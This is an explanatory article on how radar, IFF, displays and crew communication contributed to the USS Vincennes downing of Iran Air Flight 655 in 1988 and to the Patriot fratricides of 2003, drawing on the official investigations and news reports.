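# Information overload in the USS Vincennes shootdown and the 2003 Patriot fratricides

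## What were Aegis and Patriot, and what is information overload?

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that defends ships against air attack. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about eight nautical miles from the cruiser and seven minutes after take-off. Some 290 people from six countries were on board, and all died. The crew believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter.

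During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army batteries of Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, shot down two aircraft of their own coalition. The military calls firing on one's own or allied forces fratricide. A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March when a Patriot crew mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's emissions. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) records that the pilot and navigator both died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala, south of Baghdad, killing its pilot, whom CBS News named as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's finding that operators at two Patriot batteries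 and a command centre mistook the Hornet for an incoming Iraqi missile.

Judging whether these crews had more information than they could handle requires knowing which parts of the work the machines did and which parts people did.

### From radar echo to missile

Any air defence system, at sea or on land, has to get through roughly the same steps before it fires.

1. Detect: the radar sends out pulses and receives an echo from something in the air.
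2. Track: the computer joins successive echoes into one record, called a track, with a number, a position, a speed, a height and an identity.
3. Classify: a person or a program settles what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
4. Identify: a person or a program settles whose it is, and labels it friendly, hostile or unknown.
5. Authorise: someone with the authority to do so permits the shot, or a setting chosen beforehand permits it.
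6. Launch: the missile leaves, and the system guides it to the target.

An operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

Classifying and identifying are the hard steps. A radar measures an object's position and movement, but not its nationality or intent. Those must be inferred from other evidence, such as a coded radio reply, an answer to a spoken warning, the emissions of the aircraft's own radar, or an airline timetable, and each of these can mislead. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators called sight the only positive way to tell a friendly or commercial aircraft from a potentially hostile one, but the Vincennes had no fighter in the air to go and look. Her crew misidentified the aircraft they shot down, whereas Patriot's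 software misclassified the Tornado as a missile.

### What Aegis did, and what it left to people

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, reviewed the investigation and listed Aegis's strengths. Its radar had a long range, and the system reacted quickly. It could track many objects at once, automatically share that information with other ships, and combine radar data with other information on its displays.

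Those displays stood in the combat information centre (CIC), the room where a warship's crew gathers sensor data and controls the weapons. Four large screens, each 42 inches square, faced the captain and the senior officers. They showed every track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could attach a label of up to 24 characters. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to select its track at a console and read its altitude more than once on a small numerical display.

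Crowe also wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The ship's radar operators could not even tell a large contact from a small one. An airliner and a fighter on the same course therefore looked alike on the screen until someone labelled them, and on the Vincennes an operator attached the label "F-14". People also made the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers radioed his superior and got his agreement, an operator pressed the button that authorised firing, and Rogers turned the key.

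The chief benefit of a long-range radar is time, but the Vincennes lost much of that benefit because it was so close to land. Bandar Abbas was only 47 nautical miles from the ship when the radar first reported the airliner, so the crew detected it almost as soon as it took off. Crowe conceded that Aegis loses much of its advantage close to an airfield on land. The investigators made the broader point that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could reach further, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate a target.

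### What Patriot did

Patriot gave more of this work to software. The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) calls it the first fully automated, software-driven weapon of American air defence artillery. Its basic unit is the battery, which has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter. During an air battle, only the shelter is staffed. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier runs the communications.

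Patriot's computer classifies a track largely by how it flies. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system compares the track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of a coded radio reply, with criteria stored in the software, and shows the crew the matching symbol for a track that meets them. This is useful because a crew cannot see an object many miles off in the dark. But the computer can give an aircraft the symbol for an anti-radiation missile if the aircraft descends towards a battery as such a missile would, and the symbol does not show how close the match was.

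In semi-automatic mode, the system then fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, which Hawley traces to an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles, it fires unless an operator stops it. This means that in automatic mode the system fires if the crew cannot decide.

Working in automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, which means overseeing an automated process and stepping in when needed instead of operating it directly. Engineers often call this being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for being close to all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could steer an engagement short of halting it. He also doubts that people are very good at supervisory control in general, because they have to stay alert for long periods and still understand the situation well enough to intervene in seconds.

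A battery normally fights as part of a battalion. Up to six batteries report to the battalion headquarters, where an officer called the tactical director and an assistant monitor them all from consoles much like those in the battery. Radio carries voice and data between the two levels, with relay stations where hills or distance get in the way. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later manual chapter, says that a battery's computer can exchange data only in Patriot's own internal format. The battalion has the equipment to communicate with Air Force control centres and other systems. A battery therefore gets its wider data picture of the sky through its battalion, and if that link is weak the crew has little beyond its own radar, which does not rotate and covers only one sector. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its battalion. Its communications equipment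 was still on its way from the United States, so it reached the battalion through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

### Coded replies and permission to fire

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a coded reply. The reply comes in one of several modes, which can work separately or at the same time. Four modes matter in these two cases.

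| Mode | Who uses it | What a reply is worth |
|---|---|---|
| I | Military aircraft | An unencrypted code; all coalition aircraft used it in Iraq in 2003 |
| II | Military aircraft | Points to a military aircraft, though not to a particular type |
| III | Civil and military aircraft | Very little on its own, since any aircraft can send it; air traffic controllers rely on it |
| IV | Military aircraft, encrypted | Strong evidence of a friend, since the sender needs the right codes |

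A valid Mode IV reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is not good evidence that it is an enemy. The transponder may have failed or be switched off, or the unit on the ground may not have the codes. Both kinds of problem were present the night a Patriot shot down the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode I codes.

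In the Gulf in 1988, Mode IV could not distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, because neither would have carried American codes. That left Modes II and III. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation found that Iranian military aircraft had at times sent Mode III and followed commercial air routes, so a civil reply from inside an airway did not prove that an aircraft was civilian. A Mode II reply was some evidence that an aircraft was military, because Airbus had never delivered an airliner with that mode, but the operator also had to be sure which aircraft had sent it.

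Rules of engagement are orders that set out when a force may fire. The government deleted nearly all of the 1988 rules from the public version of the investigation but left in one principle, that a captain's primary responsibility is to defend his ship against attack or the threat of imminent attack. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules and a reminder that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

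The Patriot crews of 2003 had a narrower task, which the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes as defence against tactical ballistic missiles, short-range missiles such as the Scud. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Under these rules, a target's classification determined what the crew could do about it. The Tornado, as an aircraft, was outside the battery's assigned task, but the crew could shoot at it in self-defence if it was classified as an anti-radiation missile.

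### Overload and the conditions people confuse with it

Information overload means that more information arrives than the people on watch can check and combine in the time they have. A dispatcher during a flood can handle any single call, but with thirty callers waiting she sends out crews before comparing the addresses. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command in 1988, had something like this in mind when he endorsed the Vincennes investigation. He suggested that the Navy build "peak overloads" into simulated battles and measure their effect on the people at the consoles.

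Time compression means that the time left to decide shrinks as an aircraft or missile approaches. A lorry driver who sees brake lights in fog has only one fact to deal with, but about a second to react. Crowe put the closing speed of Flight 655 at five to six miles a minute. At six miles a minute, an aircraft 30 miles away arrives in five minutes, and one 12 miles away arrives in two. According to the investigation, Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

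Overload and time compression are easy to confuse because overload is partly defined by the time available. Suppose an officer has eight reports to check and each takes ten seconds, so he needs 80 seconds. He is not overloaded if he has four minutes, but he is if he has one minute, even though the number of reports is the same. A shortage of time can therefore cause overload, but it can also do harm without overload, as with the lorry driver. The remedies differ too. A better display may cut the time per report from ten seconds to five, but it cannot delay the aircraft's approach. Crowe made much the same point when he wrote that Aegis could not lengthen the captain's decision time.

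A lapse of vigilance is a failure of attention after a long stretch in which nothing has happened. For example, a night guard who has watched an empty car park on a monitor for six hours misses a man climbing the fence. The problem starts with too little information, so it is nearly the opposite of overload. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the 2003 shootdowns and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His description covers two conditions, since the boredom wears down vigilance and the minute of panic is time compression.

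Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output more than its track record justifies, and checking it too little. For example, a pharmacist might hand over a prescription at ten times the usual dose because the checking software raised no alert. Relying on a machine with a good record is often sensible. Hawley warns of the opposite mistake, in which operators trust the automation too little during a mass missile attack and cannot keep up by hand.

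Automation bias and overload can look the same from outside, because in both cases nobody checked. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the crew would have done with five more quiet minutes. Overloaded people would have used the time to check, while people with a strong automation bias might well have left the label alone because they saw no reason to doubt it. The test is hard to apply afterward, and a crew with no time to check may have to rely on the machine whether or not they trust it. It also matters whether the crew trusted the machine or other people. On the Vincennes, the computer tracked the airliner's altitude correctly, and the false reports of a descent came from people.

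## What happened aboard the Vincennes before it fired?

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the U.S. Department of Defense gives the fullest account of the minutes before the launch. His team compared the crew's testimony with Aegis recordings of what the radar measured and which buttons most operators pressed. These data were excellent and establish what the airliner did, but analysts could not recover what the captain and his two senior officers did at their own consoles. The crew also taped many voice circuits, but not nets 15 and 16, the internal circuits on which operators reported to the captain, so much of what people said inside the CIC is known only from memory.

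Fogarty gave all times in Greenwich Mean Time, marked with a Z. Flight 655 took off at 0647Z, or 10:17 a.m. in Bandar Abbas.

### What the crew expected

The crew had several reasons to expect an attack from the air. Iraq had attacked USS Stark little more than a year earlier, and Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on Captain Rogers's decision. On 18 April 1988, American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms after a mine damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts. Eleven Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas that day, and USS Wainwright fired on one that ignored warnings and kept approaching. Most of that day's fighting took place in the waters where the Vincennes met Iranian gunboats on 3 July.

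On 25 June, Iran moved at least one and possibly up to three F-14s from their home field at Bushehr to Bandar Abbas. F-14s flew a patrol from there every day until 2 July, when USS Halsey had to warn one away. The message informing the Vincennes of the move called it an increased threat to allied aircraft but did not mention ships. Fogarty found no record of F-14s making bombing attacks, but intelligence reports said that Iran was adapting its fighters to carry anti-ship weapons. Commanders had also warned of retaliation for recent Iraqi victories and of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend.

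Standing orders made it harder to rule out an aircraft as a threat. Crews had to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". In its guidance for the Gulf, the Navy named a suicide attack as the most serious threat and predicted that it would come from a craft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment. A crew that took this seriously could not rule out an aircraft just because it flew like an airliner.

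Recent experience also suggested that the aircraft was military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, according to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July. The command in the Gulf first sent its ships airline timetables on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. They listed Flight 655 for 9:50 a.m. on Tuesdays and Sundays. On the Sunday of the shootdown, it left 27 minutes late. No other airliner was due out of Bandar Abbas until 12:40 p.m., so anyone who read the timetable and allowed for a delay had only one flight to consider.

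The Vincennes had left San Diego at short notice in April and missed two of the exercises that ships normally completed before going to the Gulf. Her crew had never been in combat. In May, during an exercise off the Philippines with 17 attacking aircraft, they had practised picking out attackers among ordinary air traffic. But they had relied mainly on encrypted Mode IV replies, which were no help with Iranian aircraft.

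### The people who passed the reports

Rogers had rearranged his team for the Gulf. The Vincennes coordinated air defence for all the American ships there, under the radio call sign "Golf Whiskey", or GW. Rogers gave this job to an experienced officer who had served on the ship for five years, and seated him on his left. So the ship's own air warfare coordinator was a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for the post.

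| Position | Work on 3 July |
|---|---|
| Captain | Commanded the ship and two others, and turned the firing key |
| Tactical action officer | Ran the fight against the gunboats and steered the ship for it |
| GW | Advised the captain on air threats, and reported by radio to the admiral in charge |
| Air warfare coordinator | Operated the console that assigned missiles to an air target |
| Tactical information coordinator | Shared track data with other ships, and called out ranges and altitudes |
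| Identification supervisor | Queried aircraft by IFF and announced what they were |

Rogers meant reports on aircraft to go from the operators to the air warfare coordinator, then to GW, and then to him. In practice the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor, both enlisted men, spoke directly on the internal nets, where everyone could hear them. Fogarty concluded that the tactical information coordinator saw the air warfare coordinator as weak and took the lead himself. Fogarty also thought GW had too many jobs. GW was coordinating air defence for both the ship and the force while describing the air and surface battles to the admiral, which made it harder for him to judge the aircraft independently.

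Rogers depended heavily on what these men told him. He did not usually read the numerical display at his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do it.

The ship's doctrine reserved net 15 for the officers and senior operators who coordinated the fighting. On 3 July many others had joined it, including the electronic warfare staff and the man writing the situation reports. The circuit worked so poorly under this load that the crew had to switch between nets 15 and 16. Operators knew the standard procedure for calling a particular person but did not always use it, and one testified that it was hard to get information across.

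### What else the crew was doing

The confrontation with the Iranian gunboats began more than three hours before Flight 655 took off. At about 0330Z the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven boats approach a Pakistani merchant ship, and soon counted 13. At 0615Z the crew of the Vincennes's helicopter reported that some of the boats had fired on them, after seeing flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. The Vincennes and the Montgomery closed in at high speed, got permission to fire, and opened fire at 0643Z, four minutes before Flight 655 took off. People later disputed whether Rogers needed to be in that fight and where his ship was during it.

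The Vincennes did not stop firing until 0703Z, so the airliner's whole flight took place during the battle. Rogers considered the boats the more immediate danger. They were faster and more agile than the cruiser, and he feared they would rush the ship together and rake its upper decks with rockets and gunfire.

At 0650Z a round stuck in the forward gun. To keep the after gun pointed at the boats, the tactical action officer put the rudder over 30 degrees at 30 knots. The ship heeled sharply, and books and loose equipment fell off desks and consoles in the CIC. The U.S. Department of Defense report also mentions the noise of the guns and flickering lights in the large screens.

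An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft was flying about 60 miles to the west. The Vincennes crew worried that it was passing their position to an attacker, although the P-3's crew had answered a radio challenge by saying they were on a search mission and would stay clear. Rogers had controlled the Montgomery since 0620Z, and at about 0650Z he received orders to also take control of the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away. His helicopter was still airborne, and he was preparing to direct American aircraft on their way from outside the Gulf.

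Rogers faced all of these demands at once, and GW faced most of them. The operators on the air side had fewer things to follow. In Fogarty's timeline, the tracks they selected on their consoles were nearly always the airliner or the P-3. The timeline covers only the air engagement, so it may understate their work, but nothing in it suggests that the number of aircraft overwhelmed them.

### From 0647Z to 0654Z

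At 0647Z, the radar picked up the airliner over the runway, 47 nautical miles away and at 900 feet. Seven operators called up its track, and another followed orders by labelling it "unknown assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast. Several people later recalled hearing during this minute that Iranian fighters had taken off, though some remembered F-4s and others F-14s. Many thought the report came from the ship's signals intelligence room, whose staff denied making it.

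**0648Z.** The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable when the track first appeared. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked for a scheduled flight at the air warfare coordinator's request and found none, partly because of the darkness of the CIC, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The airliner was now 44 miles away at 2,500 feet. In the same minute, the Sides reported it to the other ships as track 4131, which replaced the Vincennes's own track number, 4474.

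At 0649Z, the air warfare coordinator ordered radio warnings. The first went out on the military distress frequency, when the aircraft was 40 miles away at 4,000 feet. The Navy had briefed ships to use the international distress frequency for airliners, and the Vincennes began sending warnings on that frequency a minute later. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centres. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

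At 0650Z, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply on his IFF display, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14 to all stations. The airliner had sent no such reply. The tactical information coordinator queried the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply, which civil aircraft use, but he also reported an F-14 to other ships. Another operator labeled the aircraft an F-14 on the large screen, and GW told the admiral that an F-14 was approaching, 32 miles out. In the same minute, the gun jammed and the order to take control of Sides arrived.

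At 0651Z, when the aircraft was 28 miles away, GW told Rear Admiral Anthony Less that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked whether he agreed. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He was aboard his flagship in Bahrain, where the data link was not working, so he could not check the identification. The crew's warnings were inconsistent at this point. They addressed an "Iranian fighter" on the military frequency but told the same aircraft on the international frequency that its identity was not known.

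An officer in the CIC had meanwhile noticed the aircraft climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, he jumped up and told Rogers and GW "possible COMAIR", the Navy's abbreviation for commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. The timeline records no follow-up, and Admiral Crowe wrote that nobody else in the CIC questioned the F-14 label. On Sides, two sailors remembered deciding that the aircraft was a "Haj" flight, the ships' nickname for Flight 655. One said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not recall it.

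**At 0652Z**, the aircraft was 20 miles away, and GW asked to fire. Rogers held off because his crew had detected none of the radar emissions they would expect from an attacking fighter. Instead, he let the air warfare coordinator point a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which Navy guidance listed as a further form of warning. A fighter pilot might have noticed the radar, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect it. GW thought the aircraft then veered towards the Montgomery, although its recorded course hardly changed.

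The tapes show the aircraft still climbing at this point, and the crew's radio warnings gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Some operators, including the one who sent the warnings on the military frequency, later remembered it starting to descend around this time.

**0653Z.** The aircraft was 16 miles away at 11,230 feet when USS Sides gave the last warning on the international frequency. The captain of Sides had already turned his attention to the P-3, having judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, partly because of its path and lack of radar emissions. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not flying at him and he was not fighting gunboats.

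The tactical information coordinator began calling out the aircraft's range whenever there was a pause on the net. He testified that he was afraid the surface battle would make the senior officers forget the aircraft. Fogarty found that the ranges and altitudes on net 15 were correct until about 0653:45Z, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. The coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. GW passed the descent on to Rogers as a fact, without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said of the men who reported it, "I had no reason to doubt them."

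The air warfare coordinator was having trouble with his console. When he pressed the button to engage the target, the system prompted him to select a weapon. He tried "assign" and then "engage" again, and got the same prompt each time. The missile system supervisor kept pressing the button that requested the coordinator's authorisation, but the coordinator had not completed the sequence.

**At 0654Z**, the aircraft was 12 miles away, at 12,370 feet and still climbing. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05Z. The first missile left the ship 17 seconds later and the second a second after that, as another operator was preparing one more warning. At about this time, the airliner's pilot made a routine report to Bandar Abbas that he was climbing past 12,000 feet. The first missile hit at 0654:43Z.

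### How long Rogers had

General Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds between the first detection and the decision to fire, but Rogers had only about half of that. Fogarty's figure of three minutes and 40 seconds puts Rogers's first awareness of a threat at roughly 0650:25Z, the minute of the F-14 announcement. Crist wrote that GW first reported the aircraft to Rogers as an incoming F-14 that was not answering challenges. Rogers therefore heard of the aircraft only after it had been labeled a fighter.

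The captain had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide what to do about the aircraft. Crist described him as preoccupied with the gunboats and the jammed gun for most of that time, with his own display still set to follow the boats.

Rogers gained a little more than a minute by waiting when the aircraft was 20 miles away, judging by its recorded speed. Fogarty took the delay as a sign that Rogers understood how serious the decision was. But Rogers also received worse information during that time. According to Crowe, the first report that the aircraft was descending reached him only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

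According to Crist, Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within about ten miles. Crowe explained that this distance mattered because Rogers wanted enough room to fire again if he missed, and wanted to stay out of range of Maverick missiles, which Iranian fighters carried. Fogarty gave the Maverick's range as up to 13 miles, so by that measure the aircraft was already close enough to attack. Crist wrote that Rogers decided when the aircraft was nine miles away, but according to the tapes it was between 12 and 10 miles away when he turned the key. This suggests that the distances people remembered were a little off too.

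### Recorded and reported altitudes

U.S. Department of Defense investigators compared what Aegis recorded with what the crew remembered seeing. Ranges below are in nautical miles and altitudes are in feet.

| Range | Recorded | Recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 7,000 | 9,000 (air control supervisor) |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 (operator sending warnings on the military frequency) |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 (combat systems coordinator) |
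| 15 | About 11,000 | 11,000 (tactical information coordinator); 7,700 (air control supervisor) |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling (tactical information coordinator); 7,800 (operator sending warnings on the military frequency) |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 to 7,800, at a remembered range of 6 miles (missile system supervisor and air control supervisor) |

In their recollections, the crew overstated the aircraft's altitude at long range and greatly understated it at short range. As a result, they remembered a steady climb as a climb followed by a dive. An altitude of 7,800 feet did appear in the Aegis data, but not until 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the airliner was falling.

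The number of witnesses who believed the aircraft was descending is weaker evidence than it looks. Crowe noted that three others on watch supported the tactical information coordinator's belief, but he was not sure they had reached it independently. One man who recalled a sudden drop at 12 miles had only heard about it, and his console did not display altitude. The combat systems coordinator, who had last checked the altitude at 22 miles, never saw the aircraft descend.

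The crew gave this testimony days later, when their memories might already have changed, but the ship had made the same error on the evening of 3 July. It reported then that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe similarly said in his first public statement that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles an hour. He also placed it outside its normal air corridor. Aegis had recorded it inside the corridor and climbing, at 383 knots, or about 440 miles an hour.

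## Why did the crew think a climbing airliner was a diving fighter?

The crew mistook Flight 655 for an F-14 mainly because an operator matched a radio reply from another aircraft to the airliner's track. Their false belief that it was diving is harder to explain, because their own consoles showed the correct altitude the whole time. Rear Admiral Fogarty suggested several explanations in 1988, and Captain Rogers later added another.

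### How the airliner became an F-14

The Vincennes had two ways of reading IFF replies. Aegis sent queries, matched the replies to tracks, and displayed them with each track's other data. For Flight 655, it only ever held a civil Mode III code, 6760. An operator could also query aircraft from a panel called the remote control indicator. The panel showed replies from a chosen distance, known as the range gate, but did not always match a reply to a track.

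The range gate did not follow a moving aircraft. According to the Department of Defense investigation, the identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield. If a military aircraft near the airfield answered the query, its reply would appear on his panel as though the airliner had sent it. To prevent this, he would have had to keep moving the gate by hand.

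The airliner was 47 nautical miles from the ship at the first radar report, 44 miles away in the next minute of the timeline, and 40 in the minute after that. After 90 seconds it was therefore five miles from the gate, give or take a mile or two because the timeline is in whole minutes. When the supervisor announced a possible F-14, the airliner was 34 miles from the ship. If he had still not moved the gate, the airliner was 13 miles from the place he was querying.

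Normally, the curve of the earth would have kept the ship from picking up a reply from an aircraft on the ground 47 miles away. But on 3 July, layers of air over the Gulf were bending radio waves back towards the surface and carrying them past the horizon, an effect called ducting. Using the ship's weather readings, the Joint Electronic Warfare Center estimated that one such layer reached 78 feet above the sea and another about 485 feet, and concluded that both extended the range of the ship's radar and IFF. Fogarty thought a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply, but nobody established which aircraft it was.

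An error about the airliner's Mode III code may also support this explanation. Several of the crew remembered the code as 6675 instead of 6760, and the ship reported 6675 that evening. Fogarty attributed the error to faulty memory, but if the aircraft on the ground was answering in both modes, the supervisor could have read both wrong codes from his panel.

The crew could have caught the mistake when the tactical information coordinator's second query brought only a Mode III reply. But that reply did not rule out an Iranian fighter, and the crew had already heard talk of fighters taking off. General Crist considered the first identification doubtful but wrote that the supervisor's announcement turned it into a "positive, authoritative identification".

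The large screen in front of GW, the officer advising Rogers on air threats, also made the aircraft look less like an airliner because it showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Flight 655 was well inside the airway, a little over three miles from the centre, but Rogers had seen other airliners keep to the centreline and considered this one's position unusual.

### Reading a climb from changing numbers

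The large screens didn't show altitude, so operators had to read it from the small displays at their consoles, which listed it among eleven kinds of information about a track. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to remember one altitude reading and compare it with the next.

In its last 43 seconds, the airliner climbed from 12,370 to 13,500 feet, or about 26 feet a second. A crew member who checked its altitude twice, ten seconds apart, would have seen a rise of only about 260 feet. In the same ten seconds, its range fell by about a mile, which was much easier to notice.

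Some operators looked much less often. The air control supervisor said his third look was at 30 miles and his fourth at 15 miles, although he also recalled an altitude of 9,000 feet at 20 miles, where the tapes show about 10,000. With so few readings, a single wrong one is enough to make a climb look like a descent.

Admiral Crowe saw part of the engagement reconstructed on an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island, Virginia. He thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted vital data on the large screens, so senior officers would not have to keep looking back and forth between displays.

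### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice when he found that the testimony did not match the tapes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. They suggested that the mismatch came from scenario fulfilment, which means unconsciously distorting new data to fit a situation one already expects. They thought the tactical information coordinator was sure that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, so he may have unconsciously rejected numbers that did not fit an attack.

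Crist called this the most reasonable explanation. He pointed out that the coordinator could not have read a descent from his console, which would have shown a climb. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, published before the Pentagon released the report, said the investigation attributed the misreadings to combat stress. Fogarty was more cautious, writing that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

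The direction of the errors supports the theory. The crew remembered the aircraft as lower and faster than it was, which made it seem more like an attacker. The reports that it was speeding up were true, but it only went from 371 knots at 16 miles to 385 at 10.

The timing fits the theory less well. The coordinator heard the F-14 announcement at about 0650Z, but the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until about 0653:45Z. If his expectation distorted what he saw, the distortion began more than three minutes after the announcement. One possible reason is that a climbing aircraft 30 miles away could still be an attacker getting into position, but at 12 miles he would expect it to dive. However, the theory does not predict when the distortion should begin, and it is hard to test on one man after the event.

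### Range mistaken for altitude

Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake. The coordinator might have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or swapped range and altitude when he read his display. Fogarty called this "entirely possible" but did not examine it in detail. The coordinator's testimony fits a swap surprisingly well.

| Range in miles | Recorded altitude in feet | Range misread as thousands of feet | Altitude the coordinator recalled |
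|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 11,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| 12 | 12,370 | 12,000 | No change since 15 miles |
| 11 | Between 12,370 and 12,950 | 11,000 | No change since 15 miles |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 | 10,000 and falling |

If he read the altitude correctly at 15 miles and then mistook the range for the altitude, he would have got exactly the figures he remembered: 11,000 feet at 15 miles, 11,000 at 11 miles and 10,000 at 10 miles. The mistake would also have been easy to miss because the two numbers nearly matched at about 12 miles, when the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet.

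Crist gave the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who mistook the aircraft's distance in miles for its altitude in thousands of feet would always get this rate, since the supposed altitude would drop by 1,000 feet with each mile the aircraft came closer.

This explanation is still a reconstruction from one man's memory, because nobody recorded the net he spoke on. It also doesn't explain why the operator sending warnings on the military frequency remembered a descent starting between 25 and 20 miles. But it explains where the coordinator could have got his numbers, which scenario fulfilment does not. The two explanations can also work together, since a man under stress could swap two numbers and not find the result odd because he expects a dive.

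### The memory of 7,800 feet

Several crew members remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet before or during the missile launch. The operator sending warnings on the military frequency testified about that altitude, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Fogarty concluded that at least the air control supervisor was remembering the altitude of the wreck as it fell.

The wreck passed through that height 71 seconds after Rogers turned the key, so the reading cannot have influenced his decision, but it may have changed what the crew remembered. A man who saw 7,800 feet on his display after the launch could easily have placed it a minute earlier when he testified days later. Another crew member recalled hearing the number after the shot, so the number may also have spread by word of mouth.

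This makes much of the testimony about a dive unreliable, but it does not explain the coordinator's reports before the launch.

### The second aircraft numbered 4474

Rogers offered another explanation, which Dotterway (1992) recorded in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* after interviewing him several times. Dotterway was a US Air Force captain, and the work was his master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

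American and allied ships shared their tracks over a data link, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. Aegis matched the Vincennes's track 4474 to the Sides's track 4131 as the same aircraft. It then kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone.

According to Rogers, the destroyer USS Spruance then happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. When the airliner was about 20 miles from the Vincennes, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the data link used by the Vincennes and brought this track with it. Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?", not knowing that the airliner's number had changed. An operator typed 4474 on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and the display showed him the A-6's data. He reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

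The tapes confirm part of this story. At 0652Z an operator at a console called FC-1 selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that track number was 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two of the crew later recalled the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded 385. This match is the best evidence that the A-6 data reached other people in the CIC.

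Fogarty's finding and Rogers's account can both be true. Fogarty found that no track had a "dual designation", meaning two aircraft sharing one number on the link, and concluded that no mix-up between tracks had occurred. But his finding was about track 4131. In Rogers's account, the number 4474 belonged to only one aircraft at a time, first the airliner and then the A-6.

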